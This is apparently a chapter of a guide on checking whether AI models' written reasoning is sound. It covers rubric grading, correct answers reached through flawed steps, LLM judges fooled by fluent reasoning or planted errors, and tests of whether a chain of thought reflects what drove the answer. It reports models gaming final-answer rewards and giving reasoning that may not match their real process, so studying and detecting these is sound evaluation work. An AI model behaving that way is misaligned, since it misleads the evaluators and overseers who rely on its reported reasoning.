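Graders normally see the question, the answer key and the model's rationale, but they also need a rubric. A general rubric lists types of error that could occur in any solution, such as a skipped step or a miscalculation. An item-specific rubric lists what a sound answer to one question must contain. For the PCR question, it might require the rationale to explain that a band appears only when DNA has been copied, and that the control should have contained no DNA to copy. It could also list claims that make a rationale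 fail outright, such as the claim that the control has no primers. Without that rule, the opening explanation would earn partial credit for mentioning stray DNA.

A grader who knows that an answer is correct may read a muddled explanation charitably. The usual remedy is to blind the grader by removing the final answer, mixing accepted attempts with rejected ones, and hiding which model wrote each. Blinding is often incomplete because most explanations lead up to their answer or repeat it.

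At least two people should grade some of the same rationales independently, so that the evaluator can measure their agreement. Raw agreement can mislead because graders sometimes agree by chance. Two graders who each mark a random 90% of rationales as sound will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two random graders would have a kappa of zero.

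The evaluator needs a rule for accepting or rejecting a pass based on the grades. A strict rule rejects a pass for any error in the reasoning, and a lenient one only for an error that the answer depends on. Some rationales are too short to judge under either rule. For example, "A reagent was contaminated" contains no mistake, but it doesn't show that the model can explain why the band appeared. It seems better to record such a pass as undetermined than to accept or reject it.

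### Unsound passes in mathematics

The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where graders can usually tell whether one step follows from another. An early case is Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, scored only its final answers, then read its solutions to 100 problems by hand. The problems came from MATH, a set of middle-school and high-school problems, with 20 from each of five difficulty levels. When the mid-sized version of Minerva answered each problem once, about 8% of its correct answers came with wrong or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest level the figure was 30%, based on at most 20 problems.

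Repeated attempts made the problem of correct answers with unsound reasoning worse. The same model reached the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems, but its most frequent answer was right on only about 43%. To find out how many of the additional passes were unsound, Lewkowycz and colleagues read the correct solutions to 25 of 270 problems on which exactly one attempt had the right answer and a different answer was the most common. One problem asked how many integers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. The model cubed 25 and 250, took logarithms of the results, concluded from them that the list contains four cubes, and gave the correct answer, 222.

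They estimated that roughly 30% of such passes were unsound. Applying this rate to the 41% of problems that only repeated sampling had solved, and the earlier 8% to the other 43%, gives 0.41 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.92, or about 68%. They put the true figure above 68%, because they had looked for unsound passes where these were most likely. (Their appendix prints 65% for the same calculation, apparently by mistake.)

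The result for the 25 solutions also depends heavily on the verdict rule. The table repeats the calculation with four definitions of an unsound pass, each wider than the one before.

| Solutions counted as unsound | Share of the 25 | Resulting pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | 16% | 74% |
| Also those that needed a diagram the model could not read properly | 24% | 71% |
| Also those with a minor mistake | 40% | 64% |
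| Also those with unexplained steps | 56% | 58% |

The 30% estimate falls between the second and third definitions. With so few solutions, sampling error alone could move it by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied repeated sampling more systematically in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. They ran three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics, all open-weight, on problems from three benchmarks. In many of the tests, a model wrote up to 256 solutions to a problem, and a second model trained to predict correctness helped select one. Human annotators then checked the selected solutions step by step. They marked a solution with a correct answer as unsound if it skipped an essential step, contained a logical or calculation error, or showed a misunderstanding of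 a concept or the problem, but they could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether or not the annotators also had to judge the reasoning sound. But the gap between the two measures persisted, so extra sampling did not eliminate correct answers with unsound reasoning. These were more common on harder benchmarks. On AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, they were also more common among general-purpose models than mathematical ones. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher rate than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors. One of its solutions outlined a plan to count the cases, derive a formula and simplify it, but gave the right answer without doing any of this.

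Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any sample has the right answer, fell the most when the annotators removed unsound solutions. It had been far higher than the score based only on the selected sample, but much of that gap disappeared.

Pass@k counts unsound passes as well as sound ones, so it can be high even when a model can never solve a problem properly. If each attempt has probability q of being a sound pass and u of being an unsound one, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q − u)^k, while the probability of at least one sound pass is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is zero and the model has a 1% chance of an unsound pass per attempt, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%. Hazard evaluations use far fewer attempts, but with ten attempts and a 5% chance of an unsound pass, the score would still be 40%.

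Wang and colleagues did not test models that write long chains of thought. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested some in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, but they mainly studied a small Qwen model that they had trained by rewarding correct final answers. Four annotators examined the Qwen model's solutions to problems from four benchmarks, and the researchers sorted 131 flaws in solutions with correct answers into six classes.

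| Class | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a rule on three numbers and declares it true for all | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
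| Irrelevant error | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these classes should worry an evaluator more than others. A solver who forgets to rule out division by zero may still have the skill the problem tests, but one who cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 does not understand fractions. A single rate of unsound passes counts both errors the same way.

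Of these classes, miracle steps are most like the shortcuts in the previous section, because the answer seems to come from somewhere other than the written reasoning. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer each problem without written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those in the other classes. The miracle class has only 21 cases, so part of that difference could be chance.

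The researchers think memorised answers probably contributed. Random guessing can't explain the result, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. But partial calculation remains a real possibility. For a problem whose answer is 809, the model's candidates included 1,012, 1,350 and 1,518, which are too large to be AIME answers. They look more like estimates from the numbers in the problem than attempts to remember the solution.

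Guessing matters more when the model has many attempts. On AIME problems from 2024, the small model found a sound solution within 1,024 attempts 26.7% of the time, and its pass rate was 31 points higher when only the final answer counted. A program that picked random numbers from 0 to 999 would get about 64% of the answers right within the same number of attempts. When Mang and colleagues rewarded the model for reasoning that satisfied a rubric written for each problem, instead of for the final answer alone, the rate of sound solutions rose to 62.6% and miracle steps became 71% less common. Training that rewards only the final answer therefore seems to be one cause of unsound passes.

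Larger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. On these problems, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These models are now more than a year old. The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary benchmark, because the researchers chose problems that tended to produce unsound passes.

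### Rubrics for biological data analysis

Scientific tasks are harder to grade because competent analysts can take different routes to the same conclusion. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) therefore grade only the decisions that any sensible route must include, which they call chokepoints. In each of their benchmark's 24 tasks, an agent draws a conclusion from data on which genes are active at each location in a tissue.

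In one task, the agent has to describe the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its metastases. The chokepoints include combining the location data with the cells' lineage data, and using lineage rather than similar gene activity to match metastases to their origin. The designers wrote each rubric after reproducing the result, having other scientists review the task, and reading attempts by several models.

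The benchmark score depends only on the final answer. Fifteen combinations of model and agent software made 72 attempts each, and the best three each passed 8. Diks and colleagues also had four language models grade 792 of the attempts using the rubrics. Attempts that passed earned an average of 72.2% of the rubric points, compared with 45.8% for those that failed. A randomly chosen pass had a 79% chance of having a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failure.

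The correlation between rubric score and passing was only 0.24, which understates the relationship because just 5.9% of the attempts passed. When an outcome is this rare, the correlation is small even if passing and failing attempts have clearly different scores. If half the attempts had passed, the same difference in scores would have produced a correlation of about 0.46.

Even so, neither score can replace the other. Only 34.2% of the attempts with rubric scores in the top tenth passed, so most agents that completed nearly every step in the rubric still reached the wrong conclusion. Passing attempts missed more than a quarter of the rubric points on average. Some of those passes may be unsound, but the rubric may also have included steps that a valid analysis didn't need.

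Only a person reading the attempt can tell these cases apart, and Diks and colleagues did so for 75 attempts. They deliberately included passes with low rubric scores, failures with high ones and attempts on which the judges disagreed. They identified seven patterns of behaviour:

| Pattern | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Chose the wrong conclusion at the end, or gave a partly correct answer (two patterns) | 38 |
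| Missed important information about the samples, or a sanity check | 12 |
| Compared the wrong groups | 10 |
| Used an unsuitable method for spatial data | 6 |
| Relied on prior biology or hints in the answer vocabulary | 6 |
| Failed at computation or data handling | 3 |

The six attempts that relied on prior knowledge or hints are the clearest shortcuts, since the agents did not reach their answers by analysing the data. Diks and colleagues deliberately picked unusual attempts, so six out of 75 is not an estimate of how common such shortcuts are. The twelve attempts that missed information include some at tasks where the designers had deliberately swapped the labels for adult and aged mice, which agents consistently failed to notice.

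### Scoring the verdict and the reason separately

Reading a model's reasons matters most when the answer is a simple yes or no. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked models whether short programs simulating heat, waves and fluid flow were physically valid. They took 32 working programs and made a faulty version of each, for example by reversing a plus or minus sign. The faulty versions still ran, but their physics was wrong. Each faulty version came in four forms, some with misleading comments or meaningless variable names, which made 128 faulty programs. The models first judged each program by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, such as running the code or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict and a brief justification.

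Correct verdicts of "invalid" were also assessed on whether the justification named a real defect and whether it made false claims about the code.

| Model and setting | Faulty programs recognised | Justifications with a false claim about the code | Justifications that named no real defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 120 of 128 | 21% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, low thinking | 123 of 128 | 4.9% | 0% |
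| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high thinking | 124 of 128 | 3.2% | 0% |

On verdicts alone, the older model scores 94% and the newer one, at its high setting, scores 97%. If a pass also requires the model to name at least one real defect, the older model falls to about 65% and the newer one stays at 97%.

One failure came from the older model with its thinking switched off. It ran a faulty program, found invalid numbers in the output and correctly called the program invalid. But it attributed the error to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was the same as in the working version, and missed the reversed sign elsewhere. A programmer who followed its explanation would have changed a correct line and left the error in place.

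Berman and colleagues used a stronger language model to grade all 488 justifications, including those from the older model without thinking. The grader was given the working program, the faulty one and a note on the expected symptom. They could not hide the verdict from the grader, because 89% of the justifications mentioned the model's validity score. As a check, an expert graded 20 of the justifications without seeing the automated grades. The expert and the grader agreed on whether the justification named a real defect in 19 cases and on whether it made false claims in 18, with kappas of about 0.83 and 0.74. In both disagreements about false claims, the grader marked as false a statement by the older model that the expert accepted, so the 21% may be slightly too high.

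The same method would suit tests of whether a model can find security flaws in software. If half the samples are vulnerable, a model that calls code vulnerable is right half the time by chance, and even when it is right, it may have objected to a harmless line. An evaluator could require the model to name the faulty operation, the input that triggers the fault and the consequence, and could then report the share of correct verdicts that meet this standard. ExploitGym has a similar rule that working exploits must use the intended flaw, but it checks what the model did instead of what it wrote.

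### Where human graders struggle

Expert reading is slow, so evaluators apply it to small samples. Diks and colleagues read 75 of 1,080 attempts, the expert in the simulation study read 20 of 488 justifications, and Wang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to grade large datasets by hand. Experts may also be unable to grade some problems. Mang and colleagues dropped four because they were too difficult for the annotators or because the annotators were unsure how to interpret the solution. This would be a serious obstacle in virology, where specialists averaged only 22.1% on SecureBio's questions. A grader who could not have answered a question needs a written justification of the correct answer, and will find it hard to assess a rationale that follows different reasoning.

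Graders who know the subject can also overlook errors. Lewkowycz and colleagues present one of Minerva's solutions as an example of correct reasoning with unexplained steps. The problem asks for the product of sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) and sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). Minerva added and subtracted the numbers inside the arcsines, which gave 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The product is correct, but the true factors are about 0.805 and 0.112. Under Mang and colleagues' definitions, this would be a numerical coincidence, and a strict grader should have counted the solution as unsound.

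Graders can disagree about which errors are minor even when the rubric is clear. Wang and colleagues illustrate calculation errors with a solution that puts a sum at about 3.318 instead of about 3.847. The problem asked only for the whole-number part, which is 3 in both cases. Their annotators counted the solution as unsound, but another grader could have ignored the error under the same instructions.

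A rationale that leaves out a step is ambiguous in a different way. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a model has to find the largest possible sum of the absolute values of a quadratic's coefficients, given that the quadratic stays between −1 and 1 on an interval. It assumes without explanation that the quadratic reaches 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, and gets the right answer. The researchers class this as an unjustified assumption, and the solution is certainly incomplete as a proof. But the assumption gives a Chebyshev polynomial, a well-known solution to such problems, and a mathematician might have started from the same assumption. A grader can't tell from the text whether the model knew this or made a lucky guess. The grader could ask it to justify the step, but a good reply would show only that it can defend the assumption now.

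A related problem is that item-specific rubrics favour the methods their designers expected. In the spatial-biology study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 passed equally often with the same agent software, but Gemini's average rubric score was 46.5% and GPT-5.5's was about 63%. Diks and colleagues suspect a weakness in the rubrics or the answer keys. The averages are limited evidence for this because they come mostly from failed attempts, but rubric scores also differed between models when the researchers controlled for the task and the result. Some of the difference may come from how a model writes up its work.

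It also matters when a model writes its explanation. In the first stage of the simulation study, the answer form asked for the verdict before the reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the verdict, although any hidden thinking before it could have. Training can also make reasoning look better than it is. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts found the model's reasoning generally coherent. But during training, the researchers had removed examples whose reasoning a language model judged to be poor. On some tasks, including changing a molecule's solubility, writing out the reasoning brought no clear benefit. Experts can confirm that such text is good chemistry, but they can't confirm that it produced the answer.

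### What a sound rationale adds

A sound rationale makes a lucky guess much less likely, because a model would rarely produce both the right answer and a correct, specific explanation by chance. It also shows that the model can give an explanation that would help a novice, even if that explanation does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Expert grading is weaker evidence that a model can solve new problems. Published problems often come with published solutions, which the model may have memorized. Graders can catch a model that has memorized an answer it cannot derive, because its reasoning tends to include a miracle step. If it has also memorized the derivation, experts will find nothing wrong with its reasoning and cannot tell whether the model worked it out.

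Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore ran separate checks for memorisation. They searched part of Minerva's training data for 100 problems that the model had solved with high confidence and found none of them. They also scored the overlap in word sequences between its correct solutions and the official ones, from 0 to 100. Only 160 of 5,000 problems had a solution that scored 80 or more, and removing the similar solutions barely changed the model's accuracy. Finally, they took 20 problems it had solved, reworded them or changed their numbers, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. This last check is the most convincing, because comparing wording can miss a remembered solution that the model has paraphrased.

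In research tasks, a model can often predict a study's result without remembering it. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026), in *BioStudyBench*, gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers published after its training data ended. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it matched the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that reported an effect. On their 25 full tasks, in which agents find and analyse public data, GPT-6 Astra passed 94.7% with data and tools and 50.7% with neither. The researchers note that a flawed analysis can still produce the published result, and that a defensible alternative can miss it. An expert who reads the analysis can identify many such cases. But if the analysis is sound and the model would have predicted its result anyway, the expert needs the run without data, or one with altered data, to tell whether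 the analysis made any difference.

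## Language models as judges of reasoning

Experts can read a few dozen rationales carefully, but some studies produce tens of thousands. Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer, reasoning or transcript. Berman and colleagues used one to grade physics justifications. A passing grade is weak evidence of sound reasoning if the judge bases it only on the correct answer and doesn't check the steps.

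### CoT-Pass@k

CoT-Pass@k is a version of pass@k that also uses a judge to check the model's reasoning. It came out of a dispute about the common practice of training models by rewarding correct final answers. A model trained this way beats the original on a single attempt, but the original often catches up on pass@k as k grows. Some researchers concluded that this training only helps a model find solutions it could already reach. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that many of the original model's passes relied on unsound reasoning, and designed the metric to leave those out.

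The evaluator samples n solutions to a problem and keeps the c solutions whose final answer matches the key. A judge reads each of these three times and votes each time on whether the reasoning is free of errors. The evaluator then counts the solutions that won a majority of votes. If there are d of them, d replaces c in the usual estimator for pass@k:

CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k).

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem and four have the right answer.

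| Solutions counted | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four with the right answer (ordinary pass@k) | 40% | 97.6% | 100% |
| One, if the judge approves only one of the four | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| None, if the judge rejects all four | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When k equals n, one approved solution is enough for full credit on a problem, so the judge can lower the score only by rejecting every correct solution.

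One of Wen and colleagues' cases shows what the metric is for. The problem was to find the greatest number that is always below the square of one diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would have led to 960. It then put a corner at the wrong distance from the centre and arrived at 480, the right answer. The judge flagged the assumption about the square.

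On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the original model caught up with the trained one on pass@k but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@k, even with 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues concluded that the training does improve reasoning, but this conclusion depends on the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters. They checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand. They also reported results for two other voting rules, one that accepts a solution if any of the three votes approves it and one that requires all three.

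They argue for voting on the grounds that if the judge wrongly approves a flawed solution with probability p, and its votes are independent, all three votes will be wrong with probability p³, which is under 3% when p is 30%. But the votes come from the same model reading the same text, so their errors may well be correlated.

### Planting errors to test the judge

Error injection tests a judge directly. The evaluator plants a known error in a solution and sees whether the judge's verdict changes. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, did this with Wen and colleagues' own prompt and voting procedure. They took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models to competition and school-exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Simple text edits turned each solution into five versions:

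- The clean version is the original.
- The version with a planted number changes one number in the middle of the reasoning to a near miss, for example by swapping two digits. The final answer stays right.
- The truncated version lacks the last quarter of the reasoning but still ends with the right answer.
- The version with a wrong answer keeps the reasoning intact and changes only the final answer.
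- The version with a consistent wrong answer replaces the right answer with the same wrong number everywhere it occurs, so the reasoning appears to support it.

Each of three judges voted three times on every version. V4-Flash is a large DeepSeek model, Qwen3.6 has 35 billion parameters, and R1-distill is the judge that Wen and colleagues used. The table shows how many solutions each judge accepted by majority vote.

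| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Planted number, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Truncated, right answer | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Consistent wrong answer | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The clean version and the one with a planted number have the same final answer, so a judge can tell them apart only by reading the steps. None of the three judges accepted the version with the planted number noticeably less often than the clean one. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted far fewer solutions in the version that keeps the clean reasoning but gives a wrong answer, so these two judges can evidently reject a solution when something at the end looks wrong.

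The verdicts of V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 seem to depend mainly on whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Both models accepted the consistent wrong answer more often than the plain wrong answer. A judge that checked the mathematics should accept the consistent one less often, because it damages more of the reasoning. R1-distill doesn't fit this pattern, but it accepted most of the wrong answers in either form.

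Taking three votes on each solution did little to help. V4-Flash approved 96% of the solutions with a planted number in at least one vote and 90% in all three. If its votes had been independent and equally likely to approve every solution, it would have approved only about 29% in all three. R1-distill's votes were much less stable, splitting on 22% of the clean solutions for which it returned three verdicts. When all three votes had to approve, it accepted only 36% of clean solutions but 67% of truncated ones, partly because a missing verdict counted as a rejection.

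A lenient grader might treat a single changed number as a typing mistake, especially if the later steps use the correct value. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each planted number affected the steps after it. A truncated solution may also contain a full derivation, since models often end a long chain by rechecking an answer they already have. So the test probably overstates how often the judges miss errors that matter. But the prompt includes an instruction to look for calculation errors even when the answer is right. Leniency towards typing mistakes also does not explain why two judges preferred a wrong answer that had spread through the reasoning.

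### Why the gap almost disappeared

If judges mostly approve any reasoning that agrees with a correct answer, CoT-Pass@k should be close to pass@k for a model that usually answers correctly. Taşaltı and colleagues tested this by comparing older Qwen2.5 models with current Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models on four of their benchmarks. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem, and Qwen3.6 judged the reasoning in those with correct answers. At k = 64, pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@k by an average of 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the current ones.

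Part of the change comes from the judge's approval rate, which was 61.6% for the older models' correct solutions and 94.8% for the current models'. The rest comes from current models producing more correct solutions per problem. When an older model solved a problem, it usually had at most eight correct solutions out of 64, and in 80 of 116 such cases the judge rejected them all. A current model usually had at least 33, and the judge rejected them all in one of 287 cases. With 33 correct solutions, even a judge that rejected each one at random with 90% probability would approve at least one about 97% of the time.

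A small gap therefore cannot show that the reasoning is sound, because it would also appear if the judge missed most flaws, or if it rejected most of the solutions to each problem but approved one. The error-injection results make it plausible that the judge missed most flaws. The share of individual correct solutions that the judge approves would be more informative than CoT-Pass@64, although that share still depends on whether the judge can detect flaws.

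The larger gap for the older models is harder to dismiss, because judges rejected more than a third of those models' correct solutions, with good reason in cases like the rhombus problem. Wen and colleagues' original comparison used a Qwen2.5 model, so their conclusion about training may still be right. But judges can produce nearly the same overall figure without being equally good at finding errors. Four judges put the older models' average gap within two points of one another, even though R1-distill accepts 71% of plain wrong answers and V4-Flash accepts 18%.

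### Token limits

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators limit how many a model may use. A solver that reaches the limit before stating its answer fails the problem. On the English AIME problems, two Qwen3.5 models reached a limit of 16,384 tokens in 84% to 90% of their attempts. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. At both limits, pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 were equal, so the judge's approval gave no sign that the first score was mostly due to the token limit.

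A judge's token limit can create a gap where there would otherwise be almost none. A judge that runs out of tokens before giving a verdict cannot approve the solution, so the solution may lose its majority even though no vote went against it. Gemma 4 ran out of tokens on 33% to 54% of its judgments of the Qwen3.5 models' long solutions. Across all the current models' solutions in this mode, the average gap was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6 judging the same solutions. Counting Gemma 4's unfinished judgments as approvals removed 92.7% of its gap. This figure is an upper bound on the effect of the token limit, because some of those judgments would have ended in rejection.

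### Right answers that excuse bad reasoning

Text edits can leave most of an argument intact. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the arguments more thoroughly. They built 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition problems, all with the right answer. Some had their steps in random order, some lacked an essential step, and some were circular. For others, they removed a necessary fact from the question, so the solution relied on information the question no longer gave.

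Nine reasoning models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, graded the solutions from 0 to 3. Any mark below 3 on a flawed solution counted as detecting the flaw. All nine were good at solving the original problems, recognising sound solutions and marking down wrong answers. But when a flawed solution had the right answer, OpenAI's o1 detected the flaw only 25.2% of the time, GPT-5 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which did best, 83.4%.

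The models did worst on solutions with a missing step, though some of those failures may reflect disagreement about how much detail a solution needs. The 195 people whom Sun and colleagues tested on easier school problems also did little better than chance on these solutions. But overall, people were nearly as good at grading the flawed solutions (74.5%) as at solving problems (80.8%). The models, by contrast, solved almost all of their problems but often failed to notice that a solution made no sense.

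Sun and colleagues tested whether the correct answer caused the mistaken approvals by adding one to the final answer in flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted. The reasoning stayed the same, but the models reversed their verdict in 51% to 87% of cases. Replacing only the models' internal representation of the answer had a similar effect. A correct answer is therefore one cause of approval for these models. The type of flaw matters too, because the models detected circular arguments much more often than missing or disordered steps, even when the answer was right.

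Judges can also fill in reasoning that a solution lacks. In one problem, a collector has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution cites several invented principles and concludes that there must be 20 trucks because 20 is the number that fits. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and described the explanation as equivalent to t + 2t = 60. That reading is not absurd, because the solution does describe the relation in words, but the solution never works out why t is 20, and the judge supplied that step itself. In a hazard evaluation, a judge that fills gaps like this could credit a model with knowledge that a novice would not find in the model's explanation.

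According to Taşaltı and colleagues, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted errors in step-by-step mathematical solutions and found that language model judges were much better at detecting that a solution contained an error than at locating it. Wen and colleagues' judge showed the same weakness in one geometry solution. It correctly objected that the model had swapped two squared lengths in a matrix, but gave the wrong position for at least one of them. Detection may be enough for a pass rate, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the error would mislead a novice also needs to know which step is wrong.

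### Fluent reasoning for wrong answers

Reasoning can also persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess answers with and without the reasoning behind them. In one test, a small model answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The judges did not see the answer key. These error rates follow from the published results:

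| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 16%, 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 9%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 9%, 44% |

The small judge accepted far more wrong answers when it could read the reasoning. The two stronger judges used the reasoning to find errors, but they also rejected many more correct answers. With the reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the key on 76.2% of the answers, slightly below the 76.8% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

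Persuasive reasoning can mislead stronger judges too. All the judges accepted wrong answers more often when they were given reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger writer than the small model. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. So the judges responded to how smoothly the text read as well as to whether it was true.

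These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the results show why an evaluator should measure both kinds of error. A judge that accepts bad reasoning too often leaves unsound passes in the score. Rejecting sound reasoning is the more dangerous mistake when a developer is deciding on safeguards, because it discards evidence of a real capability.

### Where judges agree with experts

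Some language-model judges agree fairly well with experts, including Berman and colleagues' grader. But that grader could compare each faulty program with a working one, so its task was much narrower than deciding whether a long proof is sound.

In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often LLM judges agreed with human annotators on complete proofs. In their logic problems, a conclusion follows from the given facts in at least two ways, and a model has to find as many of the proofs as it can. Three judges, each with a reference to compare against, agreed with the annotators on 71% to 84% of the proofs.

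Wu and colleagues did better with a mixed method. A language model translated each step into formal logic, and a conventional theorem prover checked whether the step followed. The method's verdicts agreed with the annotators' on about 95% of the proofs, and it needed no reference. However, the researchers had generated the problems from formal logic, which makes them unusually easy to translate back. The method also cannot check a factual claim, such as one about an enzyme, unless someone supplies the facts.

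Agreement of 84% may be enough to decide which passes an expert should read first, but not to treat the judge's verdict on a single pass as settled. An evaluator who has measured a judge's error rates can correct the score for them. Agreement with another judge is even weaker support, because two judges that both base their verdicts on the final answer will agree whether or not the reasoning is sound.

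Judges have also improved. In Sun and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 caught flaws more than three times as often as o1. The researchers suggest that some developers may already have found ways to train models to evaluate reasoning better. An evaluator therefore has to test the judge she plans to use, with the same prompt and limits.

### Two checks, and how far the results carry over

Taşaltı and colleagues propose two checks for any metric that relies on a judge. The first is to publish how the judge's approval rate changes when researchers plant errors in solutions but leave the correct final answers in place. If the rate doesn't fall, the metric can't distinguish sound reasoning from damaged reasoning. A few hundred solutions are enough, and in their study this test used about a sixth of the tokens that the main judge used to compare the older and current models. Failing the check is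 good reason not to rely on a judge's approvals, but passing it doesn't prove that the judge catches the errors models make naturally, which can be less obvious than a changed number.

The second check is to report the judged score next to the ordinary one, at more than one token limit and with the model's extended thinking both on and off. Readers can then see how much the judge changes the score and whether the difference comes from its verdicts or from a token limit that is too low.

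Both checks would work outside mathematics, but their error rates may be different there. Taşaltı and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested only mathematics, where the judges could often work out the answer themselves. A judge may be unable to do that on a difficult virology question. If the evaluator gives it the answer key, it could approve weak reasoning because the final answer matches the key. Without the key, it has to decide whether unfamiliar claims are true, which is closer to Tu and colleagues' factual questions, where the small judge did very badly.

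Errors in biology are often false facts in arguments whose steps otherwise follow. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives the example of an argument that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup, that its capital is Dubai, and that Dubai is therefore the capital of the host country. The conclusion follows, but Qatar's capital is Doha. A judge that checks only whether each step follows would approve this argument. A judge may not use relevant documents well even when it has them. When a small judge with such documents chose among candidate answers to 300 questions, it got 47 right, compared with 46 for a simple majority vote.

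The planted errors also need more care in biology than in arithmetic, where changing a digit nearly always makes a calculation wrong. Changing an incubation time from 30 minutes to 31 usually makes no difference, so an expert would have to choose changes that matter. For the PCR question, she could take a sound explanation of why stray DNA produced the band, insert the claim that the control contains no primers, and leave (b) as the answer. If the judge approves both versions equally often, its approval doesn't indicate whether a student could safely follow the explanation.

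In cybersecurity, when a model has to explain why a piece of code is vulnerable, an evaluator needs a judge or an expert to grade the explanation. She could test the judge directly with pairs of programs like Berman and colleagues', because she knows which line she changed. She could give the judge correct verdicts with explanations that wrongly identify a harmless line as the cause, and count how many it accepts.

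## Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

An expert or an LLM judge can find the error in the PCR explanation, but neither can tell from the text whether the false claim about primers led the model to choose (b). To find out, an evaluator has to intervene. She can add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. She can also cut the chain of thought short and ask for the answer immediately, or insert an error into the chain and check whether the answer reflects the error.

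The hint test measures whether the stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. Cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error into it tests whether the reasoning influences the answer. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, for example by reporting a hint in reasoning that has no effect on its answer.

### Planting a hint

The evaluator asks the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a professor believes the answer is (c). If the model answers (b) without the hint and (c) with it, the hint most likely caused the change. The evaluator then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which it does.

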